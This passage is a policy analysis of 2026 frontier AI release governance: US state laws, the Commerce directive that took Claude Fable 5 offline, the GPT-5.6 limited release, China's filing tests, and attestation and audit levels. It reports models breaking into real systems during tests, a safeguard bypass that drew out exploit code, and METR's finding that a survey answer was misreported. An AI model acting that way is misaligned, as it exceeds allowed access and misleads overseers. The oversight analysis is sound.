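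Binding companies to their own promises may also encourage them to promise less. In February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic replaced firm commitments with a weighing of benefits and risks. It gave other reasons for the change, and the timing doesn't prove that the law was a motive. But a prosecutor would find it far easier to show that a company had failed to install a named safeguard than that it had misjudged whether a model's benefits justified its risks.

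Developers do not seem to find the state laws very burdensome. OpenAI opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the Hugging Face attack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that OpenAI has also endorsed the three laws' shared template as the basis of a de facto national standard.

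Judging by the first year, these laws mostly make companies document release decisions they would have made anyway. They have the most influence where a company's framework is specific enough for someone to prove a breach. The Illinois audits could increase that influence from 2028, because a company that relies on its own reading of an ambiguous rule will have to defend that reading to an independent auditor. The audits could also give companies another reason to write rules that are hard to break.

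## How did the US federal government come to review models before release?

No federal statute requires an AI developer to get approval before it releases a model. But in 2026 the US government restricted access to two of the most capable models, one by legal order and the other by request, and set up a voluntary review for developers. The table shows the main steps and how binding each one was.

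| Date in 2026 | Step | Force |
|---|---|---|
| May | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has testing agreements with five developers | Voluntary |
| 2 June | President Donald Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | Instructs federal agencies and leaves developers free to take part or not |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | Legally binding until Commerce withdrew it on 30 June |
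| 26 June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to a small group of customers | Request; general release followed on 9 July |
| 1 August | Officials complete the review framework | Voluntary, with no published text |
| September | Officials ask developers to hold models back from the UK AI Security Institute | Request, reversed in October |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House Accord | Voluntary |

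Only the Commerce directive threatened a company with penalties, but it came early enough to affect how developers would treat the requests that followed.

### From testing agreements to an executive order

CAISI is part of NIST, the standards agency, and tests frontier models for the government. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, describes earlier agreements under which Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to major new models before and after their public release. The agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests, and they did not cover other frontier developers. The briefing does not mention any government power to stop a release.

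Trump had revoked his predecessor's main AI safety executive order on his first day in office, in January 2025, and was slow to replace it. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* notes that he pulled an earlier version of the June order amid concerns that it could make the US less competitive in AI.

The text he signed, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to create a voluntary framework for developers and a classified set of tests for advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, determines when a model is capable enough to be designated a "covered frontier model". Through the framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it, and work with officials to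 choose the "trusted partners" who will get it early.

The government can have access to the model for up to 30 days before it goes to those partners, who may themselves have it for weeks before anyone else. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer that planned to give its partners a model on 1 October could give officials access on 1 September or 30 September, and either date would fit the text.

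Of the seven parts of a release gate, the order provides a trigger and some evidence. It has no criterion for release, because the threshold only determines which models are covered. It also does not specify what should happen if government testers find something alarming, or require any public record.

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. Agencies therefore cannot cite the order as their authority for a licence. Another clause preserves their existing statutory powers, one of which Commerce used ten days later.

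### Why Claude Fable 5 went offline for 18 days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours in total helping to test Fable's safeguards before the launch. None had found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets round the safeguards for a wide range of tasks.

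On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barring it from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence, including people in the US and Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

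The evidence came from Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic at first described this as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Its later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), added that in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then ran the same tasks on weaker models. Several found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it named, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit.

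If those tests are sound, the bypass added almost no risk, because attackers could already get the same help elsewhere. The government may have been concerned that someone who can get past the safeguards for a minor task might later do so for a task that only a model of this class can perform. Anthropic replied that nobody had done this, and that perfect resistance to bypasses is probably impossible for any developer. It argued that if a narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, every company would have to stop releasing new models.

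Lutnick made the decision without a formal review by other departments. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs Commerce's export controls, told a House committee in July that this kind of letter does not require one. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House beforehand. Kessler said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether BIS had done that analysis, he said such assessments were CAISI's job.

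Commerce lifted the restrictions in two stages. On 26 June it allowed organisations on an approved list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. According to the letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick had found appropriate safeguards in place. On 30 June Commerce withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

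By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique Amazon reported in more than 99 per cent of cases. That figure alone cannot show that the model is safe. If one attempt in 100 got through and attempts were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The model's safety therefore also depends heavily on Anthropic's claim that the answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. The new classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one did.

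Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the researchers meant the old safeguards too, it is unclear which test Fable 5 had failed.

Commerce obtained commitments from Anthropic as well as the new classifier. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Commerce could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic failed to keep these commitments. Anthropic published its own, longer list, which includes early government access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, staff to work alongside the government's testers, and computing power for the testers'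 research. These commitments are formally voluntary, but Anthropic made them while the government controlled access to its best models.

The public learned most of this from the company and the press. Bloomberg published the first letter four days after Lutnick sent it. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes the post in which Lutnick himself announced the withdrawal. The post refers to an evaluation of "diversion risks", the risk that the models would reach the wrong users. Outsiders can read what Anthropic says it changed, but the government has not published what result would have been good enough.

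### Is using a hosted model an export?

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. Export rules normally restrict sending goods, software or technical information abroad. They also treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the US as an export to that person's home country. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell one company in confidence that it needs a licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that usually come before a new rule.

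Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a power to set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other concerns military intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China. The second ground fits badly because the letter shut out every foreign national. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) considers the worldwide scope unprecedented, but accepts that public information about the models' offensive abilities gave BIS some factual basis for concern.

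A more basic difficulty is that customers of a hosted model send prompts and receive answers but never get the weights or source code. Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. Congress is also considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS doesn't already have it.

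Commerce could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on enough of its answers. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. According to the essay in Harvard Law Review, the argument is unlikely to succeed, because BIS has said that merely potential access to technology does not count as releasing it. A Lawfare article written before the letter became public was less sceptical, calling the likely legal framework "at least a facially plausible" one.

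Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the directive set aside. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, so a court may never rule on them. If no court does, BIS could still threaten other developers with the same power, and few companies would want to keep a flagship model offline for months to find out whether it is legal.

Even if the legal theory is right, it works best against hosted models. The export rules exempt software that has already spread widely, so a developer that had published its weights, the one form of release that nobody can reverse, could argue that the rules no longer applied.

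### GPT-5.6 and the approved customers

Officials acted earlier on the next big release, and without a legal order. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked OpenAI to start by offering GPT-5.6 only to a few partners that the government had approved. Axios describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

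OpenAI complied on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. GPT-5.6 came in three sizes, and the largest, Sol, had improved most at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, according to Fortune (2026). *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that about 20 organisations had access.

Accounts differ on how much control the government had over that list. OpenAI wrote that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, which could mean only that it supplied their names. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the government approved access customer by customer. The June order lets a developer "collaborate" with officials in choosing partners but does not give officials the power to reject a customer, so requiring their approval would go beyond the order.

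OpenAI accepted the arrangement because it thought this was the best way to reach a wider release within weeks, and it hoped to help the administration develop a "repeatable process" for later models. But it wrote that this kind of access process should not become the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses and people who defend computer systems. General release came on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

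The two cases differ in almost every part of the decision.

| | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Export-control letter | None; a request |
| When the government stepped in | Three days after release | Before release |
| Evidence | Amazon's report of a bypass, then tests of the old and new safeguards | A preview of OpenAI's plans and the models' capabilities |
| Who decided | The Commerce Secretary | OpenAI, at the request of two White House offices |
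| Scope | Both models offline for all customers | About 20 organisations had access |
| Official explanation | Brief reference to diversion risks | Security concerns, according to an unnamed source |

OpenAI's customers fared better because none of them lost a tool they had already built into their work. Greenberg Traurig points out that companies using Fable 5 in their own software could face an interruption even if all their staff were American. Asking before launch also controls risk better than recalling a model that hundreds of millions of people can use. But Anthropic received a document that a customer could challenge in court, while the request to OpenAI left much less to challenge.

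### A finished framework that outsiders cannot read

Officials dealt with both models before the order's framework existed. They had until 1 August to complete it. On 3 August, an official told CBS News that it was final but gave no details (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose who had seen the text or when companies would start using it.

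The White House previewed the framework to selected technology companies that month. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked it to publish the text. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports their argument that secrecy entrenches the largest laboratories, because smaller and open-source developers were largely absent from those conversations. A start-up whose model proved unexpectedly good at hacking could come under review without knowing how long the process takes or what it involves.

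The text was still unpublished on 13 October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that day that the public did not know, among other things, which models the text covers or who has access to it. The text does not appear to have been published since.

Keeping the tests secret is easy to defend. If the government published a benchmark for hacking ability, attackers would learn which skills it fears most, and developers could train their models to do badly on the test. But the order calls for classifying only the benchmarking process, not the voluntary framework, which covers matters such as how a developer applies, how long officials keep the model and how they choose partners. Officials could probably publish all of that without revealing the test questions.

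The Congressional Research Service identifies weaknesses that publication alone would not fix. A voluntary review misses any developer that declines to take part, and the criteria may be too narrow or the review too short to find a problem. Gathering sensitive details of many models in federal systems also creates a target for spies. The order provides no new money and relies on existing appropriations.

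### Licensing without published rules

Conner calls the result a "de facto AI model licensing system". The description is fair if developers cannot safely ignore the review. Under an ordinary licensing law, applicants know what they must show and can usually appeal a refusal. But here, developers outside the favoured group cannot read the procedure, and the order, by its terms, creates no right enforceable against the government.

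Members of Congress made similar complaints at Kessler's hearing. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of transparent rules that apply to everyone. On the day its models went offline, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a clear and fair process set out in statute.

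The administration's order makes participation voluntary and disclaims any licensing power. Kessler called it the current framework and said he expected more rules on frontier releases, though he did not think that more regulation "equates to more national security". He also warned that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model if its developer does not follow the order's process.

That last remark undermines the rest of the answer, because a review is not really voluntary if the official in charge of export controls suggests he may use them on companies that skip it.

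A better defence of the administration is that events moved quickly. In June it faced a new kind of risk with no procedure ready, and a letter took effect in hours when a new regulation would have taken months. This explains its actions in June fairly well, but not why officials kept the framework they finished in August from most of the developers it might affect.

Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use the same powers more openly by identifying which technical features of a model concern it and publishing a control in a holding category that the export rules already have for new technologies. Every developer would then know roughly where the limit was, and the government could still act quickly when a model crossed it.

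### The dispute over British testing

In September, US officials asked developers to withhold their models from the UK AI Security Institute, and in October they reversed the request. The institute was by then an established part of pre-release testing, as its work on Fable 5 shows. The June order does not mention sharing models with foreign governments, and in mid-October Conner still considered it an open question whether the unpublished framework prevents such sharing.

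A developer that complied would have had one fewer independent group looking for faults before release. British officials would have had to rely on American findings or wait until the model was on sale. The US had some reason to want fewer people handling an unreleased model with dangerous cyber abilities, but the request covered a close ally's specialist testers, who had already done this work for an American company. Because it was only a request, its withdrawal left no rule in place, and officials could make it again.

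### The White House Accord and its deadlines

On 29 September the administration turned from reviewing models to asking companies to supervise themselves. Trump, whose preferred term for AI is "super intelligence", signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) interprets the accord as a move in the opposite direction from the June order, towards what Trump called "self-policing".

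Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that officials met the companies on 3 December and set dates for them.

| Layer | What it should do | Date set on 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use, and keep them out of systems they should not enter | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
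| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any faults | In place by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hired by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the controls and receive reports from the internal team and the auditor | Companies "will aim" to have it meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

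Each company has to hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards are due, so the auditor may start work before the standards are settled. The companies will write those standards themselves and meet regularly to agree on good practice. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method. Two auditors could therefore approve very different controls, and what an external audit can show about a particular model is a separate question.

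Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) finds no formal enforcement mechanism in it. The accord may still have some indirect force through the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices and is already investigating several AI companies. A company that falsely told the public it had met its commitments could give the commission another reason to act.

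The accord sets no condition for release. If an auditor finds that a company's controls are failing, the board committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes them, but the company can release its next model in the meantime. An auditor hired in December could affect a release decision no earlier than early 2027, and only if the company chose to wait for the findings.

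## How does China decide which models may be offered to the public?

In China, a company must complete a government filing before it offers most chatbots and similar services to the public. The Chinese test and its numerical pass marks are public, whereas American officials have not published their review framework. The test mainly covers prohibited content, so a high score provides little information about whether a model could help someone build a weapon or escape its developer's control.

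### Which services have to file

The main rules are the Interim Measures for generative AI, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued with six other national bodies in July 2023. Article 17 applies to services with "public opinion attributes" or the capacity for "social mobilisation". Providers of these services must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms, according to a 2023 analysis by the law firm Han Kun. A chatbot that discusses the news with millions of people clearly qualifies. The wording is less clear about a tool that only tidies up invoices, so officials have room to decide.

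Two weeks before the measures took effect, a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT-related services in China. Han Kun quotes the store as saying that the apps lacked permits required by earlier rules on "deep synthesis" (AI-generated text, sound and images). The regulator can therefore rely partly on app stores to keep out services that lack the required permits.

### Two filings and a registration

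A generative AI service normally needs two filings, an algorithm filing and a generative AI filing (Yin, Deng and colleagues, *Cybersecurity 2026*, 2026). Algorithm filing began in 2022 with rules for recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose the next short video, and the deep synthesis rules extended it in 2023. Generative AI filing came later and involves a much closer examination of the model. Some applications need only a registration, a lighter procedure for companies that build on a model someone else has already filed.

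| Procedure | What it covers | Where the provider applies |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing | Recommendation and generative algorithms in services that can influence public opinion | Central CAC |
| Generative AI filing | A public service based on a model that the provider developed, fine-tuned or deployed itself | Provincial cyberspace office; the CAC lists completed filings nationally |
| Registration | An application that directly calls a filed model | Local cyberspace office |

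A travel company that adds a chatbot to its website has to register the application if the chatbot sends each question to a filed model through an API. If the company instead downloads an open model and runs it on its own servers, it has to file, according to AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, even though customers may notice no difference. The distinction makes sense because a company that runs the model can also retrain it or remove its filters.

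*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024) requires a provider that builds on another company's model to choose one that is already on file. The document, from China's national committee for cybersecurity standards (TC260), also describes what a provider does before filing. The provider tests the model itself or hires an outside agency. It then writes an assessment report that marks each requirement as met, not met or not applicable, and attaches the evidence. If the provider did the work in-house, its legal representative and the managers responsible for the safety assessment and the legal review must all sign the report.

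The provincial office handles the application. In February 2026, Beijing officials said that one-to-one guidance had cut the average filing time there to two months (GMT8 Press, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026). Companies elsewhere may wait longer. Beijing also promotes its filings as an economic success, and Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) credits the city with about 30 per cent of the country's filed models. Local officials therefore have some reason to help companies pass, even though they must also examine them.

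### What score a model needs

The current national standard is GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025). It took effect on 1 November 2025 and builds on TC260's document. An appendix lists 31 risks. Eight concern violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion, promoting terrorism or harming the national image. Nine are forms of discrimination, and the other 14 include copyright infringement, invasion of privacy and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine.

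The developer writes at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks and updates the questions monthly. It also writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that the model should answer. The questions the model should answer cover sensitive subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so that a developer cannot pass by making its model refuse to discuss them.

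The table applies the marks to an invented model.

| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark | Invented result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of the 31 risks, checked by people | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% | 930 (93%) | Pass |
| Answers free of the 31 risks, checked by software | Same bank | 1,000 | At least 90% | 915 (91.5%) | Pass |
| Refusals of questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% | 291 (97%) | Pass |
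| Refusals of questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% | 21 (7%) | Fail |

The invented model is too cautious. It wrongly refuses 21 of the 300 acceptable questions, above the limit of 15, and under the assessment method in GB/T 45654 this one failure makes its output non-compliant. The developer might retrain it to answer more freely and reduce the wrong refusals to 12, or 4 per cent. But if the retrained model refuses only 282 of the 300 questions it should refuse, its score on those questions falls to 94 per cent, which is too low to pass.

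TC260's 2024 document sets the same percentages and minimum numbers as GB/T 45654, except that it splits the software check into two samples, one checked with keywords and the other with a classifier. It is also more lenient when a model fails one requirement and meets the rest. The overall conclusion would be "partially met", and the developer would have to describe how it plans to meet the missed requirement. GB/T 45654 puts only the 90 per cent mark in its main text. The sample sizes and refusal marks are in an appendix "for reference", so officials may have more freedom to accept another method.

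The 90 per cent mark applies to the model's raw output. A service can add filters afterwards, so its users may see far fewer prohibited answers than the test result suggests.

A more serious weakness is that the pass marks are averages. The main question bank needs only 50 questions on the promotion of terrorism. A random sample of 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 would contain about 25 of them. A model that gave prohibited answers to all 25 but acceptable answers to the rest would score 97.5 per cent. The refusal test might miss the problem too. If a bank of 500 had 20 terrorism questions, a sample of 300 would contain about 12, and a model that answered those 12 but refused all the others would score 96 per cent. A separate pass mark for each serious risk would solve this, although the developer would need more questions on each risk for a reliable result.

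The scores are also hard to compare because developers write their own questions. A score of 93 per cent on one company's test may be less impressive than 91 per cent on another's. The standard is also meant for regulators and outside evaluators, who could reduce this problem by testing every model with the same confidential questions.

### Weapons, loss of control and published weights

In 2024, TC260 told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to malware and to biological and chemical weapons. It set no test for any of these dangers. GB/T 45654 is longer and more detailed than the 2024 document but has no equivalent passage.

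The newer test could still catch some dangerous requests, because an answer that explains how to build a bomb might count as promoting terrorism or endangering national security. But it would measure only how often the model gives such answers, whereas OpenAI's framework covers whether a model gives a novice meaningful help with a known biological weapon. A question bank also cannot show much about what an agent would do if it found a way out of its test environment.

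Since 2025, broader guidance from Chinese authorities has discussed severe misuse and loss of control, but it does not add a pass mark to the filing test. The Chambers guide that describes the dual filing also points to a general legal basis for stronger AI risk monitoring, assessment and security supervision, which officials could use to develop tests for these risks. So far, the detailed rules have expanded mostly into other areas. Han Kun's 2026 overview of the system ends with that year's measures on AI services that imitate human interaction.

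The filing rules apply to public services, so two forms of release fall largely outside them. The first is internal deployment. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in the translation reproduced by AGORA, exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A company could therefore use an unfiled model to write its code or help train a successor.

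GB/T 45654 has no clause on publishing a model's weights for download. It defines a provider as someone who offers a service through an interface, such as a chat window or an API, so a developer that only posts its weights online does not clearly fall under the definition. Anyone who uses the weights to run a service for the Chinese public has to file, but by then the weights are already public. Users abroad never encounter the filing requirement. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, and its service is on the CAC's list, but the listing does not mean that officials approved the publication of the weights.

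The standard covers models that run on a user's own device. Users must activate the service through official channels, and the software must check the model's output, keep safety logs and receive updates when the device is online. These controls suit an assistant that a manufacturer installs on its phones, but they would not restrict someone who downloaded the model's weights and wrote their own software to run them.

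### What the public lists show

The CAC publishes new filings in batches, usually about every two months. AppInChina reports that 988 services had completed filing and 598 applications or functions had completed registration by 30 June 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2025), a timeline that is still updated, lists another 124 filings announced on 14 September. That brings the total to 1,112 filings if the CAC removed none. The CAC also announced separate batches for services on mobile devices, with seven filings in July and three in September. If the main count excludes these, the total would be 1,122.

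The lists have grown quickly. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 748 filings by the end of 2025, including 446 made that year, which implies a total of 302 at the end of 2024. A company that fine-tunes an existing model for its own service also has to file, so not all of these are separate frontier models.

An entry in the national list identifies the model, the company that filed it, its location, and the filing number and date. Providers must also show users the model's name and filing number, as Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) reports. A user can check whether a chatbot is on file, but not how it scored, who tested it or which version they tested. Under GB/T 45654, a developer should repeat its own assessment after an important update, but the list does not show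 whether this has happened.

The lists also omit applications that officials rejected or companies withdrew. Local announcements can contain even less detail. When Shanghai added 11 services in August 2026, bringing its total to 211, the available information did not include their names or functions, according to TechNode's *Shanghai registers 11 more generative AI services taking total to 211* (2026).

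### Clear marks and vague categories

The main advantage of the Chinese test for developers is predictability. A developer can measure its model against the pass marks months before it files, and a start-up can read the same text as Baidu. Anthropic's weighing of benefits against risks and the EU Code's self-chosen tiers don't give companies a common target like this. The limit on wrong refusals is also a good idea, because a regulator that punishes only harmful answers encourages developers to make models that refuse questions on difficult subjects.

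Large companies, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, helped write the standard. They know better than most officials what a model can do, but they also have an interest in pass marks that their own models can meet. In its introduction to the English translation, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology questions how far officials can enforce the stricter requirements when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so often.

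Critics object to the test's criteria. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) warns that the authorities increasingly build political requirements into the design and operation of AI systems. In the test, an answer that harms the "national image" counts against a model as much as one that promotes terrorism. Some categories are so vague that two assessors could disagree about the same answer. If they disputed 40 of 1,000 answers about modern Chinese history, one could give the model 92 per cent and the other 88 per cent, and only the first would pass it.

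Officials also have discretion over which services must file and how to treat a model that narrowly fails. They do not publish refusals or the reasons for them, so companies cannot easily tell whether officials apply the pass marks consistently, and the public cannot tell whether a politically awkward model faces a stricter review than a dangerous one.

Some non-compliant products also reach the public despite the filing requirement. In July 2026 the CAC reported that the first phase of an enforcement campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products, according to a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree. That is almost nine times the number of services and applications on the CAC's lists at the end of June, although products can break rules unrelated to filing. The same bulletin reports that China's planning agency intends to speed up work on a general AI law.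 Legislators could use that law to extend review to published weights and internal use.

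## Who can attest to a release decision, and how can an outsider check it?

The public can look up a Chinese filing but cannot read the signed safety assessment behind it. Similar problems arise wherever a developer judges its own model. An outsider may be able to rely on an officer's signature, an outside evaluator's report, a digital signature that ties a test to a file, or a proof that a particular test ran on a particular model. These kinds of evidence support different claims and fail for different reasons.

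### An officer's signature

From 2024 until January 2026, the US government required many of its software suppliers to sign a security form published by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The supplier confirmed that it built its software in secure environments, made a good-faith effort to keep its source code supply chain trustworthy, and tracked where its components came from. It also confirmed that it checked for vulnerabilities before each release and had a policy for dealing with any it found. The form covered the supplier's practices and did not guarantee that any program was free of flaws.

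The chief executive, or an employee with authority to bind the company, signed the attestation. Anyone who wilfully gave false information risked prosecution under the federal law on false statements, which carries up to five years in prison. The False Claims Act could add civil damages of three times the government's loss. A supplier that could not confirm a practice could submit a plan to fix the problem. Suppliers that preferred an outside check could use an approved assessor.

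The word "wilfully" limits what such a signature is worth, because a signatory can be honest and wrong. After searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Staff noticed the omission in August while gathering material for METR, the evaluation non-profit. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else of similar severity. An officer who had signed a statement in July that there were three incidents would have made an honest mistake.

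In January 2025, President Joe Biden ordered a stronger version of the software scheme, in which suppliers would have sent evidence for their claims and CISA would have checked it. Donald Trump removed those provisions in June. In January 2026, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) withdrew the general requirement in memorandum M-26-05, calling the process unproven and burdensome and arguing that it had put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Agencies may still ask a supplier for the form.

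OMB had a point. Agencies could request supporting documents, but a careful supplier and a careless one could both sign the same general statements, and the form did not measure whether security had improved. The 2025 plan would have produced better proof but required more paperwork. For AI, the wording of the statement matters as much as the penalty. Someone else can check a specific claim such as "This version gave usable help in 2 of 200 test requests on 3 March", but would find it hard to disprove "We follow our safety framework". An officer asked to sign the specific claim would probably want to see the results first.

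The episode also shows that another memorandum can end such a duty when it rests only on a memorandum. The EU's declaration of conformity for high-risk systems is on firmer ground because a statute requires it.

### Four levels of audit

An outside evaluator can test the officer's claim. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm safety claims or add evidence to them. How much they can confirm depends on what the evaluator is allowed to see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

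| Level | What the auditor can see | Duration and rough cost | What the audit can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of a model through an API, with safety classifiers on or off; a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some of the model's internal workings; safety cases, decision records and samples of training logs; staff in several departments | Months; $1 million or more | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
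| AAL-3, high | Every model in full, training data and internal messages about safety, with authority to examine any decision | Several years; several million dollars a year | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware and inspections at short notice | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

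At AAL-1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor could rerun a sample of the company's own tests and report that it had "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment". The second statement is much closer to what an outsider wants to know about a release decision, and to make it the auditor needs access to decision records as well as the model.

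In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that current practice reached AAL-1 at best. They recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies and thought it would become feasible by mid-2026. They considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible for now. They call their cost estimates highly uncertain, but if the estimates are even roughly right, getting access to confidential material is a bigger obstacle than money. For a company with $500 million in revenue, a $1 million audit would cost 0.2 per cent of a year's sales.

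They want auditors to examine the whole company because an accurate audit of one product can mislead. For example, a developer may control its flagship chatbot well but not an internal model with wider permissions. They also want auditors to compare the company's own rules with the industry's best practice.

### What METR found in Anthropic's evidence

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) is a detailed example of what an outsider can discover. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and any weaker Anthropic model posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Most of the company's tests of autonomous work had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

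METR received a confidential supplement with an internal review of the report, some results from monitoring for faster AI progress, and the survey questions. Its reviewers could also discuss the material with Anthropic's staff. The reviewers found that the most important survey question asked whether the model, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. The result would therefore have been the same whether sixteen people all put the chance at 49 per cent or all put it at 1 per cent.

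Five of the 16 had first given a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with them to clarify their views, but not with colleagues whose answers implied less risk. It then reported that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) reviewed the report as first published and objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR expected Anthropic to correct this.

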